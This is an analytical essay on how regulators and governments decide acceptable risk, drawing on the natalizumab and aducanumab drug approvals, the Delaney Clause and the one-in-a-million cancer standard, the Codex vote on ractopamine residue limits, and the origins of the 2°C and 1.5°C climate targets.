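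After approving a drug, the FDA may require further studies, patient guides or restrictions on distribution, as the Congressional Research Service's *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness* (2018) explains. It can also withdraw approval if new evidence undermines the case that the drug is safe or effective.

### Natalizumab: approval, suspension and return

Multiple sclerosis (MS) is a disease in which inflammation damages the brain and spinal cord. It often begins between the ages of 20 and 40, and most patients at first have relapses and then recover partly or fully. In 2004 the main drugs cut the relapse rate by about 30%. Natalizumab (Tysabri) is an antibody given by monthly infusion. It may work by keeping inflammatory white blood cells out of the brain.

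The sponsor, Biogen Idec, applied for approval in May 2004 with one year of results from two trials planned to run for two years. In the trial that tested natalizumab alone, patients on the drug had 0.25 relapses a year, against 0.74 on placebo. Earlier MS drugs had needed two years of evidence. The FDA nevertheless granted natalizumab accelerated approval, a faster route for serious diseases, on 23 November 2004, on condition that the company finish the trials. *Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy (PML) in Natalizumab-Treated Patients*, a presentation by Jones and Katz from the FDA's neurology division, reports that about 1,100 MS patients had taken the drug for a year or more by then.

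In February 2005 Biogen Idec told the FDA that two trial patients had developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a viral brain infection that usually kills or severely disables. Both had taken natalizumab for more than two years with interferon, an older multiple sclerosis drug. The company withdrew natalizumab from sale on 28 February after talks with the agency, and the FDA halted the trials. About 7,000 patients had received the drug outside trials. A review of the trial patients then found a third case, in a patient treated for Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the bowel. Two of the three patients died.

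The risk estimate came from a study of 3,116 people who had taken natalizumab in trials. The US National Institutes of Health release *Evaluation of Patients Treated With Natalizumab Finds No New Cases* (2006) reports that independent specialists reviewed 44 patients with possible signs of PML and confirmed no new cases. The three cases already known gave a risk of about 1 in 1,000 over an average of 17.9 months of treatment. With so few cases, the true figure could plausibly have been from about 0.2 to 2.8 in 1,000, and nobody knew how it would change with longer use.

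In September 2005, Biogen Idec submitted two years of results and asked to resume sales of natalizumab. The FDA's *Peripheral and Central Nervous System (PCNS) Advisory Committee Briefing Document* (2006) concluded that the drug cut relapses by about two-thirds. Disability had worsened in 17% of patients on natalizumab alone, compared with 29% on placebo. But the agency told the committee that the risk of PML was "not well-quantified", and that it was unclear for which patients the balance of benefit and risk would be acceptable. Many people with MS have a fairly mild form, and for them even a small risk of PML might be too much.

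The committee met on 7 and 8 March 2006 and heard three hours of public testimony on the first day. Pamela Clark, a patient who had paid for her own travel, said that patients understood the risks of experimental drugs. "But we also understand the risks of doing nothing," she said. Heather Smith, another patient, said that each patient had the right to make an informed choice. BioWorld also reported that Greg Shoukimas, a doctor who had treated one of the patients who died, called her enrolment in the trial "incomprehensible" because nobody had clearly established that she had MS.

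More than 40 patients came, mostly to support natalizumab's return, according to Wray in *PR View*. They were not a representative sample, since people who had improved on the drug had the most reason to travel. The family of Anita Smith, who had died of PML, spoke against the drug's return.

The trial results help explain why many patients were willing to take the risk. Among 1,000 patients like those in the trial of natalizumab alone, two years of treatment would prevent about 1,000 relapses and keep about 120 people's disability from worsening. At the estimated risk, roughly one or two of the 1,000 would develop PML. These benefits are measured against placebo, so the gain over existing drugs would be smaller, but many patients at the hearing had already tried those drugs.

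The risk was high by the standards of nuclear power. Two deaths among the 3,116 trial patients amount to a risk of death of about 1 in 2,300 per year of treatment, roughly four times HSE's upper limit for a member of the public. But that limit protects people who did not choose the risk and may gain little from it. An MS patient receives both the benefit and the risk, and can refuse the drug or stop after any dose. People who don't take the drug aren't exposed to its risk.

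The committee voted unanimously to bring natalizumab back and 7 to 5 to allow it as a first treatment, according to FDAnews' *Panel Recommends Returning Tysabri to Market*. The FDA was more cautious than that majority. It approved the drug's return on 5 June 2006 with a label that generally recommended it for patients whom other drugs had failed or who could not tolerate them. An official acknowledged that there would be more deaths (FDAnews, 2006).

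The FDA's *Questions and Answers on Natalizumab (marketed as Tysabri)* describes the conditions. Only registered doctors, pharmacies and infusion centres could handle the drug, and only enrolled patients could receive it. Patients needed a brain scan before starting and check-ups after three months, after six months and every six months after that. Biogen Idec had first proposed a voluntary programme, but the FDA wanted a mandatory one.

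Before treatment, the doctor and the patient each signed a form confirming that they had discussed the risks and benefits. *TYSABRI (natalizumab) Risk Management Plan*, a 2007 presentation by Bozic, the company's head of drug safety, reported that 99.9% of infusions went to enrolled patients and that 77% of patients did not understand the drug's benefit. The company had a commercial reason to complain that its warnings obscured the benefit, but if the 77% figure is right, many patients signed without understanding the benefit they were weighing against the risks.

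### How the estimate changed

The two patients who developed PML in 2008 were taking natalizumab alone, so avoiding other MS drugs did not remove the danger. *Neuroimaging of Natalizumab Complications in Multiple Sclerosis* reports 566 confirmed cases worldwide by June 2015 and an estimated overall risk of about 4 in 1,000. That was four times the committee's estimate.

Monitoring also showed who was most at risk. Temple (2014), in *Uncertainty in Benefit and Risk*, a presentation by a senior FDA official, gave these estimates for patients with antibodies to the virus that causes PML:

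| Time on natalizumab | No earlier immune-suppressing drugs | Earlier immune-suppressing drugs |
|---|---|---|
| 1–24 months | Below 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 25–48 months | 3 in 1,000 | 13 in 1,000 |
| 49–72 months | 7 in 1,000 | 9 in 1,000 |

For patients without the antibodies, *Monoclonal Antibodies in the Treatment of Relapsing Multiple Sclerosis* puts the risk at 0.07 in 1,000. A blood test therefore gives patients far more information about their own risk than the single figure from 2006 did, and they can reconsider treatment as the years on it add up. It is less certain how many cases the restrictions prevented. Jones and Katz ended their presentation with the question "Does it really help?", though they credited the programme with providing up-to-date counts of cases and treated patients.

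Without a numerical limit, experts can also reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence. When Biogen Idec sought approval for natalizumab in Crohn's disease, FDA staff doubted that it offered more than existing treatments, and the European Union had already refused it for that use. But the FDA's advisers backed it 12 to 3, according to Patient Care's *FDA Advisers Endorse Natalizumab (Tysabri) for Crohn's Disease*. The agency approved it in 2008 for patients whom other treatments had failed.

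### Measuring the risk that patients would accept

A public hearing gathers views only from the people who attend. Patient-preference studies survey a larger group systematically, often by having each person choose between hypothetical treatments. *Crohn's disease patients' risk-benefit preferences* used this method, with treatments that differed in symptoms, complications, time between flare-ups, steroid use, and the risks of PML, serious infection and lymphoma. For example, a patient might choose between a treatment that leaves moderate symptoms and one that relieves them but carries a higher risk of PML.

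Researchers use many such choices to estimate how much weight patients give each feature. Suppose, with invented numbers, that relief from severe symptoms adds 3 points to a treatment's appeal and each percentage point of yearly PML risk subtracts 5. The two cancel out at a risk of 3 ÷ 5, or 0.6% a year. This is the maximum acceptable risk for that benefit, and it would be lower for a smaller benefit.

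A simpler method is to ask patients directly. Berkovich, Eskenazi and colleagues, in *Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy Risk Perception in Patients Considering Natalizumab for Multiple Sclerosis*, questioned 100 American patients between 2013 and 2018. Most had never taken the drug. On average, they would accept a PML risk of up to 14.5%, more than ten times the highest figure in Temple's table. They also thought their risk would be 31.5%, about twice what they said they would accept.

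These answers are hard to take at face value. People who believed a drug was twice as dangerous as they could accept would presumably not be considering it, so many of them probably didn't understand the percentages well. All were also candidates for natalizumab, and people with milder disease might accept much less risk. The study supports giving patients clearer information more strongly than it supports treating a 14.5% risk as acceptable.

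The answers also ranged from 0.1% to 45%. Such disagreement matters less for a medicine than for a risk that everyone shares, because each patient can decide whether to take the drug. The FDA needs to know whether enough patients would reasonably accept the drug's risks in exchange for its benefits, but it does not have to find one level of risk that suits them all.

### Aducanumab: approval against the committee's advice

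In 2020 the same advisory committee considered aducanumab, another drug from the same company, by then called Biogen. The drug removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Biogen had stopped two large trials in 2019 because an interim analysis predicted that they would fail. Further data suggested that a high dose had slowed patients' decline by 22% in one trial, but the other trial showed no benefit.

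On 6 November 2020, the FDA asked its advisory committee whether it was reasonable to treat the positive trial as the main evidence that aducanumab worked. Ten members said no, one was uncertain and nobody said yes. The FDA still approved the drug on 7 June 2021, through accelerated approval, because it judged that removing amyloid was reasonably likely to help patients.

The FDA was free to overrule its advisers, but it did more damage to trust by approving the drug for removing amyloid, a ground the committee had never debated. The committee had not debated it because an FDA official said at the meeting that the agency was not using amyloid as a substitute for evidence of benefit. Natalizumab had also received accelerated approval, but for an effect on relapses, which patients can feel, whereas it was disputed whether removing amyloid helped patients.

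The FDA had also written the committee's briefing document jointly with Biogen, whereas its 2006 document on natalizumab had described the agency's own doubts. Three committee members resigned after the approval. The first label covered everyone with Alzheimer's disease, although the trials had enrolled only people in the early stages. The FDA narrowed the label a month later. In December 2022, congressional investigators called the approval process "rife with irregularities".

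Many patients and their families had wanted aducanumab and were willing to accept its risks, which included brain swelling and bleeding. Their willingness was relevant to weighing benefit against harm, but it could not show that the drug had a benefit. Refusal still acted as a check on the drug's use. Few patients took it, partly because Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, would pay for it only in trials, and Biogen announced in January 2024 that it would abandon the drug. The cost was harder to refuse because Medicare had raised everyone's 2022 premiums, partly to prepare for covering the drug.

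### Fewer committees in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025, the FDA announced that it would exclude employees of the companies it regulates from committee membership where the law allowed. It also promised patients and caregivers a larger role. Later that year, however, George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug centre, said he would like to stop convening committees on individual drugs. He called such meetings "redundant" and "a tremendous amount of work", according to Worst Pills, Best Pills.

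KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs* reports that the FDA held seven advisory committee meetings between President Trump's return to office and September, compared with 22 in the same period a year earlier. The agency had begun to publish its rejection letters, which explain decisions it used to keep private, but only after those decisions are made. Peter Lurie, a former FDA official, pointed out that a committee lets outsiders respond while the agency can still change its mind.

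There are reasons to hold fewer public advisory meetings. Some FDA staff thought the agency had at times used them for political cover, according to the National Center for Health Research's *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings*. The health department said industry leaders found them slow and expensive. But several companies publicly asked for a meeting, and at least three said the FDA had told them to prepare for one and then changed its mind.

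The FDA also disagreed with its advisory committees in three of seven cases (43%) in 2025, up from 16% of cases from 2020 to 2024, according to an investment bank's count reported in *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* (McKenzie, 2026). The agency approved two drugs that its advisers had opposed and rejected one that they had supported. At the earlier rate, three or more disagreements in seven would occur by chance about 9% of the time, so the increase is weak evidence of a new attitude. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the fall in the number of meetings.

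Commissioner Marty Makary partly replaced the committees with panels of scientists he had chosen. After one panel discussed hormone therapy for menopause, the FDA asked manufacturers to remove prominent warnings from the products, and Makary said the change was "based on" the panel. Regulatory Focus' *Experts argue recent FDA expert panels may violate* reports that two scholars, Daval and Aaron Kesselheim, questioned whether these panels comply with the law on advisory committees. Kesselheim was one of the three advisers who resigned over aducanumab.

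The committees met on 30 April 2026, for the first time in nine months, to consider two cancer drugs from AstraZeneca. Awesome Capital's *FDA’s end to 9-month adcomm drought a ‘narrow restart’* (2026) reports that some analysts welcomed the meeting while others were waiting for deeper changes at the agency. By law, before approving a drug with a new active ingredient, the FDA must either consult a committee or explain in its decision why it did not, so a hearing like the one on natalizumab is not guaranteed.

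## Food: from zero risk to a vote on residue limits

Patients can refuse a drug, but few shoppers know which additives and residues are in their food, so somebody else usually decides how much risk they take. The US Congress once made that decision itself and set the limit at zero for additives that cause cancer. For most other substances, scientists calculate how much a person can safely eat each day. In 2012 governments voted on residue limits for a drug that makes pigs and cattle leaner. The limits were based on one of these calculations and passed by two votes.

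### Congress sets the limit at zero

In the 1950s the FDA allowed small quantities of Aramite, a pesticide known to cause cancer, in food. Representative James Delaney complained that this had opened the door to carcinogens, and he wanted it "slammed shut and locked". His own bill failed, but Congress added the bill's wording on cancer to the Food Additives Amendment of 1958. Under this wording, known as the Delaney Clause, no additive counts as safe if appropriate tests show that it causes cancer in people or animals. The FDA read the law's general safety rule as requiring "reasonable certainty of no harm". *Stretching Delaney Till It Breaks* (*Regulation*, 1985) explained that this standard had never meant zero risk, but the Delaney Clause gave the agency no such leeway for additives that cause cancer.

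Congress applied the same rule to colourings in 1960. Arthur Flemming, the health secretary, had told a House committee that nobody knew how to establish a safe dose of a carcinogen. Some scientists wanted the government to be able to permit tiny amounts that experts thought were probably harmless, but the committee refused. Flemming promised to ask Congress for that power if the science improved, because he thought elected representatives should examine the evidence first.

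A legislature that doesn't know a safe dose can still set a limit above zero if it accepts a small risk for the sake of a benefit. But members of Congress saw little benefit in colourings. Delaney told the hearings that they had "no value at all, except so-called eye appeal".

In 1986 the FDA tried to make an exception by approving two dyes for cosmetics, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, although both caused cancer in laboratory animals. Government scientists had estimated the lifetime risk of cancer at no more than 1 in 19 billion for the orange dye and 1 in 9 million for the red. The FDA called these risks "so trivial as to be effectively no risk" and argued that it could disregard any lifetime risk below one in a million. Public Citizen, a consumer group, challenged the approvals in court.

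The judges in the D.C. Circuit's *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987) agreed that the risks were trivial. Eating one peanut with the permitted level of aflatoxin, a natural poison, every 250 days carried about nine times the risk of the red dye. But they ruled, "with some reluctance", that the clause had no exception for trivial risks. They also recognized that the ban could make people less safe. A company that could not use a dye with a 1 in 20 million risk of cancer might switch to a dye with a 1 in 10 million risk of some other harm, because the FDA was free to approve the second dye.

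The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) attempted a similar exception for four pesticides. The law let a cancer-causing residue pass from a raw crop into processed food as long as its concentration stayed within the limit for the raw crop. Above that limit, the Delaney Clause applied. The EPA cited a study suggesting that this distinction might have little to do with the actual risk, and that the law could therefore ban one pesticide and permit a more dangerous one. The Ninth Circuit rejected the exception in *Les v. Reilly* (1992) and concluded that any change was "for Congress to direct".

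Congress changed the rule for pesticides in the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996, which it passed largely to deal with this problem, according to *The Consequences of Consensus* (Cross, 1997). The Act set one standard for raw and processed food, a "reasonable certainty" of no harm. Newspapers reported that the Delaney Clause had ended, but Turner (1998) disputed this, and the clause still covers other additives and colourings. The new standard doesn't specify how certain is reasonable, so Congress had replaced a limit it set itself with wording that a regulator had to turn into a number. GAO, the audit office of Congress, had reported in 1994 that the EPA generally treated a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million or lower as negligible.

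The old rule still applies to colourings. In January 2025 the FDA (2025) announced that it was revoking its authorisation of Red No. 3 in food and in medicines taken by mouth "as a matter of law". Advocacy groups had petitioned for this in 2022, citing studies in which male rats developed cancer after high doses. The agency had not found a risk to people, according to Covington's *FDA Announces Revocation of Authorization* (2025). Food companies have until 15 January 2027 to stop using the dye, and drug companies have a year longer. According to DLA Piper (2025), affected companies could object in writing and request a hearing, but after *Public Citizen v. Young* they would have gained little by arguing that the risk was small.

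An absolute rule still depends on people to invoke it. Public Citizen challenged the provisional approval of Red No. 3 in the 1980s, but the dye stayed in food for almost four more decades. The rule did give a group with no product to sell a way to overturn a regulator's decision. Congress could change the rule openly, as it did for pesticides, but no one else could correct it. In 1987 the judges thought the time for Congress to reconsider the ban on colourings "may well have arrived", but the ban was still in force when the FDA applied it to Red No. 3.

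### Where one in a million came from

The FDA's figure of one in a million originated in a food scare. Shortly before Thanksgiving in 1959, the US government warned that a weedkiller had contaminated cranberries. The health department then asked the National Cancer Institute which carcinogens were safe, and at what dose. Mantel and Bryan (1961), in *"Safety" Testing of Carcinogenic Agents*, replied that nobody could answer without first choosing a permissible level of risk. They chose 1 in 100 million and described their definition of "virtual safety" as arbitrary. *The Myth of 10-6 as a Definition of Acceptable Risk* (Kelly, 1991) quotes Mantel as later saying of the number, "We just pulled it out of a hat." Measuring so small a risk directly would have taken hundreds of millions of animals, so Mantel and Bryan proposed a cautious way to extrapolate from results at higher doses.

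The FDA had to choose a risk level because of an exception to the Delaney Clause. Farmers could give livestock a cancer-causing drug, such as the growth hormone DES, if approved tests found no residue in the meat. Whether a test finds residue depends on its sensitivity, so the agency had to decide how sensitive a test must be. In 1973 it proposed requiring tests to detect any residue that carried a risk of 1 in 100 million. The final rule of 1977 changed this to 1 in a million, according to *The DES "Sensitivity of the Method" rulemakings*, an archive's notes on the FDA's notices. The notes cite a memoir that credits the change to Peter Barton Hutt, the FDA's chief lawyer, "after extensive discussions". Hutt later represented the cosmetics industry in *Public Citizen v. Young*, where the FDA relied on the same figure.

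The change made the limit a hundred times looser, but one in a million is still strict. It applies to a whole lifetime, whereas HSE's broadly acceptable level for nuclear power is about one in a million per year. Over 70 years, HSE's level allows roughly 70 times as much risk. HSE also counted deaths, while the FDA counted cancers, which are not always fatal. If all 340 million Americans were exposed to a substance at the FDA's limit, about five a year would develop cancer because of it. The true number would probably be lower, since regulators use cautious assumptions when they estimate risk.

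However, the limit applies to each substance separately. A person exposed to 100 substances at the limit would have a combined lifetime risk of 1 in 10,000. The D.C. Circuit found such totals reassuring, because it would take more than 2,000 of these chemicals to reach a hundredth of the risk from smoking. Unlike smokers, though, most people who eat a residue don't know it is there, so they haven't chosen the risk.

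A common figure saves regulators from arguing about tiny risks for every chemical, but its wide use is weak evidence that the public has agreed to it. Kelly found authorities using it as a standard for cleaning up hazardous waste, where the costs and benefits are very different from those of a cattle drug. Other American rules accept far higher risks. The National Academies list a risk of about 3 in 1,000 for emissions from zinc-oxide plants and some lead smelters, 3,000 times the food convention.

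### From six volunteers to a daily intake

Regulators use a risk figure like one in a million when they assume that even the smallest dose of a carcinogen may do some harm. For most other harms, they assume the body can tolerate a small dose with no effect, so they use an acceptable daily intake, the amount a person can consume every day for life without appreciable risk. Scientists calculate it by dividing the highest dose that had no observed effect in a study by a safety factor.

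One example is ractopamine, a feed additive that helps pigs and cattle gain weight and produce leaner meat but can speed up the heart in people. The Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives (JECFA), a group of independent experts convened by two UN agencies, evaluated it in 2004. Ungemach's *Ractopamine (addendum)* describes the study behind the committee's limit. Six healthy men took a placebo and single doses of 5, 10, 15, 25 and 40 milligrams, with 48 hours between doses, while researchers monitored their hearts. The researchers found no response at 5 milligrams and minor effects at 10. At 40 milligrams, the men's heart rates rose by about 50 beats a minute. One man left the study after the 25-milligram dose because of its effects on his heart.

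The men weighed about 75 kilograms on average, so 5 milligrams was 67 micrograms per kilogram of body weight. JECFA divided this by 10 because people differ in sensitivity, and by another 5 to protect especially sensitive people and allow for the small number of volunteers. Dividing 67 by 50 gives 1.34, which the committee rounded down to 1 microgram per kilogram a day. A 60-kilogram person could therefore consume 60 micrograms a day.

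Other starting points and factors would have produced quite different limits:

| Basis | Highest dose without an effect (micrograms per kg) | Safety factor | Daily intake (micrograms per kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six men, as JECFA calculated | 67 | 50 | 1.3, rounded to 1 |
| Six men, without the extra factor of 5 | 67 | 10 | 6.7 |
| Six men, with an extra factor of 10 instead | 67 | 100 | 0.67 |
| Monkeys | 125 | 100 | 1.25 |
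| Dogs | 2 | 100 | 0.02 |

The committee had a scientific reason to prefer the monkey data to the dog data, since the human study showed that monkeys better predict how people's hearts respond. The monkey result divided by 100 also matches the American limit of 1.25 micrograms in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Ractopamine* (2019). But the evaluation contains no calculation for choosing a factor of 5, rather than 3 or 10, to account for sensitive people and the small sample.

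Research can measure how much people differ in their sensitivity, but how many of the most sensitive people a limit should protect is a value choice, because a stricter limit protects more of them at a cost to farmers and meat buyers. A larger safety factor also shifts the burden of uncertainty from people who eat meat to people who sell it. Scientists have long admitted that there is no exact answer. In 1954 Lehman and Fitzhugh, who recommended the customary factor of 100, called it "a good target but not an absolute yardstick" (quoted in *The origin of the 10⁻⁶ "one in a million" acceptable cancer risk*).

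Ractopamine also caused benign tumours in the wombs of mice and rats. JECFA concluded that the tumours were an indirect effect of the drug's action and occurred only above a certain dose. It calculated that its limit was at least 20,000 times lower than the doses that caused them. This reasoning depends on there being a safe dose, and Flemming had told Congress that nobody could establish one for a carcinogen.

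### Codex and the vote in Rome

JECFA advises, but the Codex Alimentarius Commission, in which some 185 governments take part, adopts international food standards. Codex separates risk assessment, done by scientists on committees such as JECFA, from risk management, in which governments decide what to do about the risk. This protects scientists from pressure to produce convenient answers and leaves policy to government delegates, who represent the public at least indirectly.

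Science and policy are harder to separate in practice. As the D.C. Circuit remarked about cancer estimates, experts have to fill gaps in the evidence with assumptions, and choosing among these is partly a matter of policy. Governments can also influence the science by deciding which questions to ask. In 2012 the European Union (EU) and others opposed asking JECFA to assess zilpaterol, another feed drug, because the EU would block the resulting limits anyway. The United States objected to judging a substance before scientists had assessed it, and the Codex Commission agreed to the assessment.

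JECFA's proposed limits for ractopamine reached the last of Codex's eight steps in 2008 and stayed there for four years, according to *Codex focus on science in ractopamine debate* (2012). China supplied data on three breeds of pig, and JECFA (2010) concluded that the proposed limits were still compatible with the daily intake. After the Commission again failed to agree in 2011, American officials said in a statement published by USTR, the US trade office, that "political considerations" should not cloud Codex decisions.

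The Commission met in Rome in July 2012, with delegates from 144 member countries and observers from 36 international organisations. According to USDA's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012), discussion failed again, so Ghana asked for a vote and the EU asked for a secret ballot. Delegates agreed to the secret ballot by 92 to 41 and to hold the vote on adoption by 68 to 64. They then adopted the limits by 69 to 67, with seven abstentions according to WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug*.

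The limits allow 10 micrograms of ractopamine per kilogram of muscle, 40 in liver and 90 in kidney, according to 3tres3's *UN food safety body sets limits on ractopamine*. Someone who ate 300 grams of pork at the muscle limit would take in 3 micrograms of the drug. That is one-twentieth of JECFA's daily limit for a 60-kilogram person and about 1/1,700 of the dose that had no effect on the volunteers. Breakdown products in the meat could add to this.

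Governments have much better authority than a scientific committee to accept a risk on behalf of their citizens, but the secret ballot kept citizens from learning whether their own government had accepted this one. Deciding by vote also troubled both sides. Codex normally works by consensus, and the head of an American feed industry group said this was only the third vote in its 49-year history (All About Feed, *AFIA comments recent ractopamine developments*, 2012). The United States welcomed the result but wanted votes to remain a rare exception. In October, EU ministers regretted that a majority of "merely two votes" had set an international standard (conclusions reproduced by 3tres3, 2012).

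### Why the European Union could keep its ban

A Codex limit does not oblige any country to allow the drug. Its force comes mostly from the World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health (the SPS Agreement). Each member may choose its own level of protection and is presumed to comply if it follows Codex standards, but it must be able to justify a stricter rule scientifically if another member challenges it. The vote therefore made it easier for meat exporters to challenge bans in China, the EU and elsewhere, as Food Safety News' *Codex Adopts Ractopamine Limits for Beef and Pork* reported.

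A country has the right to choose a level of protection that accepts almost no risk, but it still needs a risk assessment that supports the measure it uses. In 1998, WTO appeal judges ruled against the EU's ban on hormone-treated beef because the ban was not based on such an assessment.

In 2009 the EU's own food safety agency, EFSA, found that the ractopamine study of six men could not support an acceptable daily intake, and that weaknesses in the data would undermine any residue limit. The study was originally designed only as a preliminary one, according to the summary in Engormix's *Safety evaluation of ractopamine in feed*. EFSA's panel agreed with JECFA that the drug was unlikely to cause cancer in consumers, and it did not find evidence of harm. The SPS Agreement lets countries impose provisional restrictions when evidence is insufficient, but they must then seek the missing information.

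Since 1996, EU law had banned the class of drugs that includes ractopamine from farming, except for some veterinary treatments. The ban also applied to imported meat. After the vote, ministers stressed that growth-promoting drugs and meat from animals treated with them remained strictly prohibited (Agence Europe, *Council concerned at authorisation for Ractopamine*, 2012).

### How much the science settled

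The American feed industry said "the focus on food safety and science has prevailed". USDA considered the scientific issues resolved except for a limit for lung tissue, and said the opposition was based mainly on "non-scientific issues related to consumer concerns".

Science settled a good deal about ractopamine's safety. JECFA and EFSA agreed that the drug was unlikely to cause cancer in people who eat the meat, and nobody had shown that residues at the proposed limits harmed anyone. A dose with no measured effect was 1,700 times the amount in a serving of pork, so the risk to a healthy adult is probably very small. Opponents who implied that the meat was clearly dangerous had little evidence.

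Two expert bodies, JECFA and EFSA, disagreed about whether the same six volunteers were enough. All six were healthy men who took single doses over a short period, whereas the limit is supposed to protect everybody for a lifetime. JECFA thought that a factor of 50, together with the animal studies, made up for this, but EFSA did not. More volunteers could have narrowed the disagreement, but people would still have had to decide how much evidence to require before allowing a drug in food.

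Setting the residue limits also involves choices. The United States sets almost the same daily intake as JECFA, yet it allows 50 micrograms per kilogram in pig muscle and 30 in cattle muscle, compared with 10 for both under Codex. The difference probably comes from later decisions, such as how to divide the daily intake among different cuts of meat. American officials defended the Codex limits as scientific while the United States allowed up to five times as much.

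Governments also disagreed about the purpose of the drug. Patients accept the risk of natalizumab in the hope of fewer relapses. Ractopamine mainly benefits farmers, though consumers get leaner and perhaps cheaper pork. A government can reasonably refuse even a very small risk for that benefit, as Congress did with colourings, or accept it because cheaper meat matters to its citizens. The EU had made its choice eight years before JECFA calculated a daily intake, so a larger study would probably not have changed its position.

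## Climate: governments adopt a temperature limit

In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments set a limit on global warming by consensus, without a vote like the one on ractopamine. They agreed to hold the rise in average temperature to "well below" 2°C above its pre-industrial level and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. Nearly every country then ratified the treaty. The 2°C figure had entered the debate 40 years earlier, in a remark by an economist.

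### From a remark to a European target

William Nordhaus, an American economist, mentioned 2°C of warming in papers of 1975 and 1977 on controlling carbon dioxide (CO2). He reasoned, as quoted in Carbon Brief's *Two degrees*, that the climate's distinct states differed by about 5°C and that the world was already near the warm end of that range. Warming of more than 2 or 3°C would therefore take the climate outside anything observed for several hundred thousand years. The point was tangential to his papers, but Carlo and Julia Jaeger, who researched the target's history, call it "perhaps the first suggestion" of 2°C as a critical limit.

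Nordhaus gave a reason for caution, but he did not show how much damage 2°C of warming would do or why slightly less warming would be acceptable. He also measured warming from the temperature of the 1970s. Later targets measure it from the pre-industrial level, which was a few tenths of a degree lower, so a 2°C limit became slightly stricter.

Randalls (2010), in *History of the 2°C climate target*, traces the 2°C limit to rules of thumb that scientists and economists developed from the 1970s, including a "traffic light" system for climate risks. In 1990 an international advisory group suggested 1°C as a limit for low risk and 2°C as an upper limit, beyond which the danger of grave damage to ecosystems would rise rapidly. In 1995 Germany's scientific advisers on global change took the warmest global average of the recent geological past, 16.1°C, and added half a degree of tolerance, a round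 number like HSE's factor of ten for nuclear power. The world was then at about 15.3°C, so this left room for 1.3°C more warming and put the limit at roughly 2°C above the pre-industrial level.

On 25 and 26 June 1996, the European Union's environment ministers agreed that warming should not exceed 2°C. They had the authority to set the EU's negotiating position, but not to decide for the rest of the world. The UN climate convention of 1992 had committed governments to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate, but it did not define "dangerous".

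### The small island states' campaign

World leaders came close to adopting a 2°C limit on warming at the Copenhagen climate conference in December 2009. A group of leaders negotiated an accord that recognised "the scientific view" that warming should stay below that limit. Several countries objected to the accord and to the way a few leaders had written it, so the full conference only took note of it. A year later, in Cancún, governments formally adopted the 2°C goal over Bolivia's objection.

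The Alliance of Small Island States thought the 2°C goal was too high. Its members include low-lying atolls that could lose much of their land and fresh water to the sea and that rely on reefs for food and shoreline protection. The alliance campaigned for a limit of 1.5°C under the slogan "1.5 to stay alive", and more than 100 developing countries came to support it. In Copenhagen and Cancún, they got governments to promise to review the goal by 2015 and consider strengthening it.

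For that review, negotiators questioned more than 70 experts in a series of meetings from 2013 to 2015. The final report concluded that governments should treat 2°C as a "defence line" rather than regard all warming below it as safe, and that less warming would be better. The evidence on 1.5°C was thinner, but the report favoured pushing the line as low as possible. It supported the islands' argument but did not establish that 1.5°C was the right limit.

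In Paris, the Marshall Islands helped organise a coalition of rich and poor countries that wanted 1.5°C in the treaty. Article 2 includes it, but in weaker terms than 2°C: countries aim at "holding" warming to well below 2°C and "pursuing efforts" to limit it to 1.5°C. In the same package, governments agreed that the treaty's article on climate losses would give no basis for liability or compensation, which mattered to the United States. The islands therefore gave up a possible claim against the countries most likely to miss the stricter goal they had gained.

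| Year | Who decided | What they decided | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | EU environment ministers | At most 2°C | EU policy |
| 2009 | A group of leaders in Copenhagen | Below 2°C, with a review that considers 1.5°C | Political accord that the conference did not adopt |
| 2010 | UN climate conference in Cancún | Below 2°C, with the same review | Conference decision |
| 2015 | UN climate conference in Paris | Well below 2°C, with efforts towards 1.5°C | Treaty, in force from November 2016 |

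The Paris limit only partly meets the definition of ratification used here, because many of the people who will live with the warming are children or not yet born.

### What scientists supplied

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a UN body founded in 1988, assesses climate research for governments. It has never declared a particular level of warming dangerous. In 2001 it wrote that science can inform decisions about what is dangerous, but that these are "value judgments" which societies make through politics. Its best-known diagram shows the risks to ecosystems, poor countries and other things people care about as coloured bars that darken as the temperature rises. The diagram shows where a risk becomes high, but not how much warming governments should accept.

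The IPCC followed this practice in the report on 1.5°C that governments requested in Paris. In 2018 it found that warm-water coral reefs would decline by a further 70–90% at 1.5°C and by more than 99% at 2°C. Sea level in 2100 would be about 10 centimetres lower at 1.5°C than at 2°C, exposing up to 10 million fewer people to the resulting risks. These findings made a strong case for the lower limit only to readers who thought the benefits were worth the cost of faster emission cuts.

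As at Codex, science and policy are not fully separate, since experts choose where a bar changes colour and governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line. But the Copenhagen accord's reference to "the scientific view" confused the two much more, because it credited scientists with a choice that the IPCC had explicitly left to politicians.

### Carbon budgets and the missing probability

The Paris Agreement names two temperatures but no probability of staying below them. This matters because nobody knows exactly how much warming a given amount of CO2 will cause. Warming rises almost in proportion to cumulative CO2 emissions, so scientists can calculate a remaining carbon budget, the amount people can still emit before warming passes a given level. A larger budget means a lower chance of staying within the limit.

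In 2021 the IPCC estimated the remaining carbon budget for 1.5°C, counting from the start of 2020, at 500 billion tonnes of CO2 for a 50% chance of staying within the limit and 400 billion for a 67% chance. At 40 billion tonnes a year, the larger budget would last twelve and a half years and the smaller one ten. Emitting at that rate for the extra two and a half years would raise the chance of exceeding 1.5°C from one in three to one in two. A government could choose either budget and say it was pursuing the Paris goal.

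Forster, Walsh and colleagues (2026), in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, updated the budgets in June 2026 with the IPCC's method:

| Chance of staying below 1.5°C | Budget from 2020 (billion tonnes of CO2) | Budget from 2026 (billion tonnes of CO2) | Years left from the start of 2026, at 42 billion tonnes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
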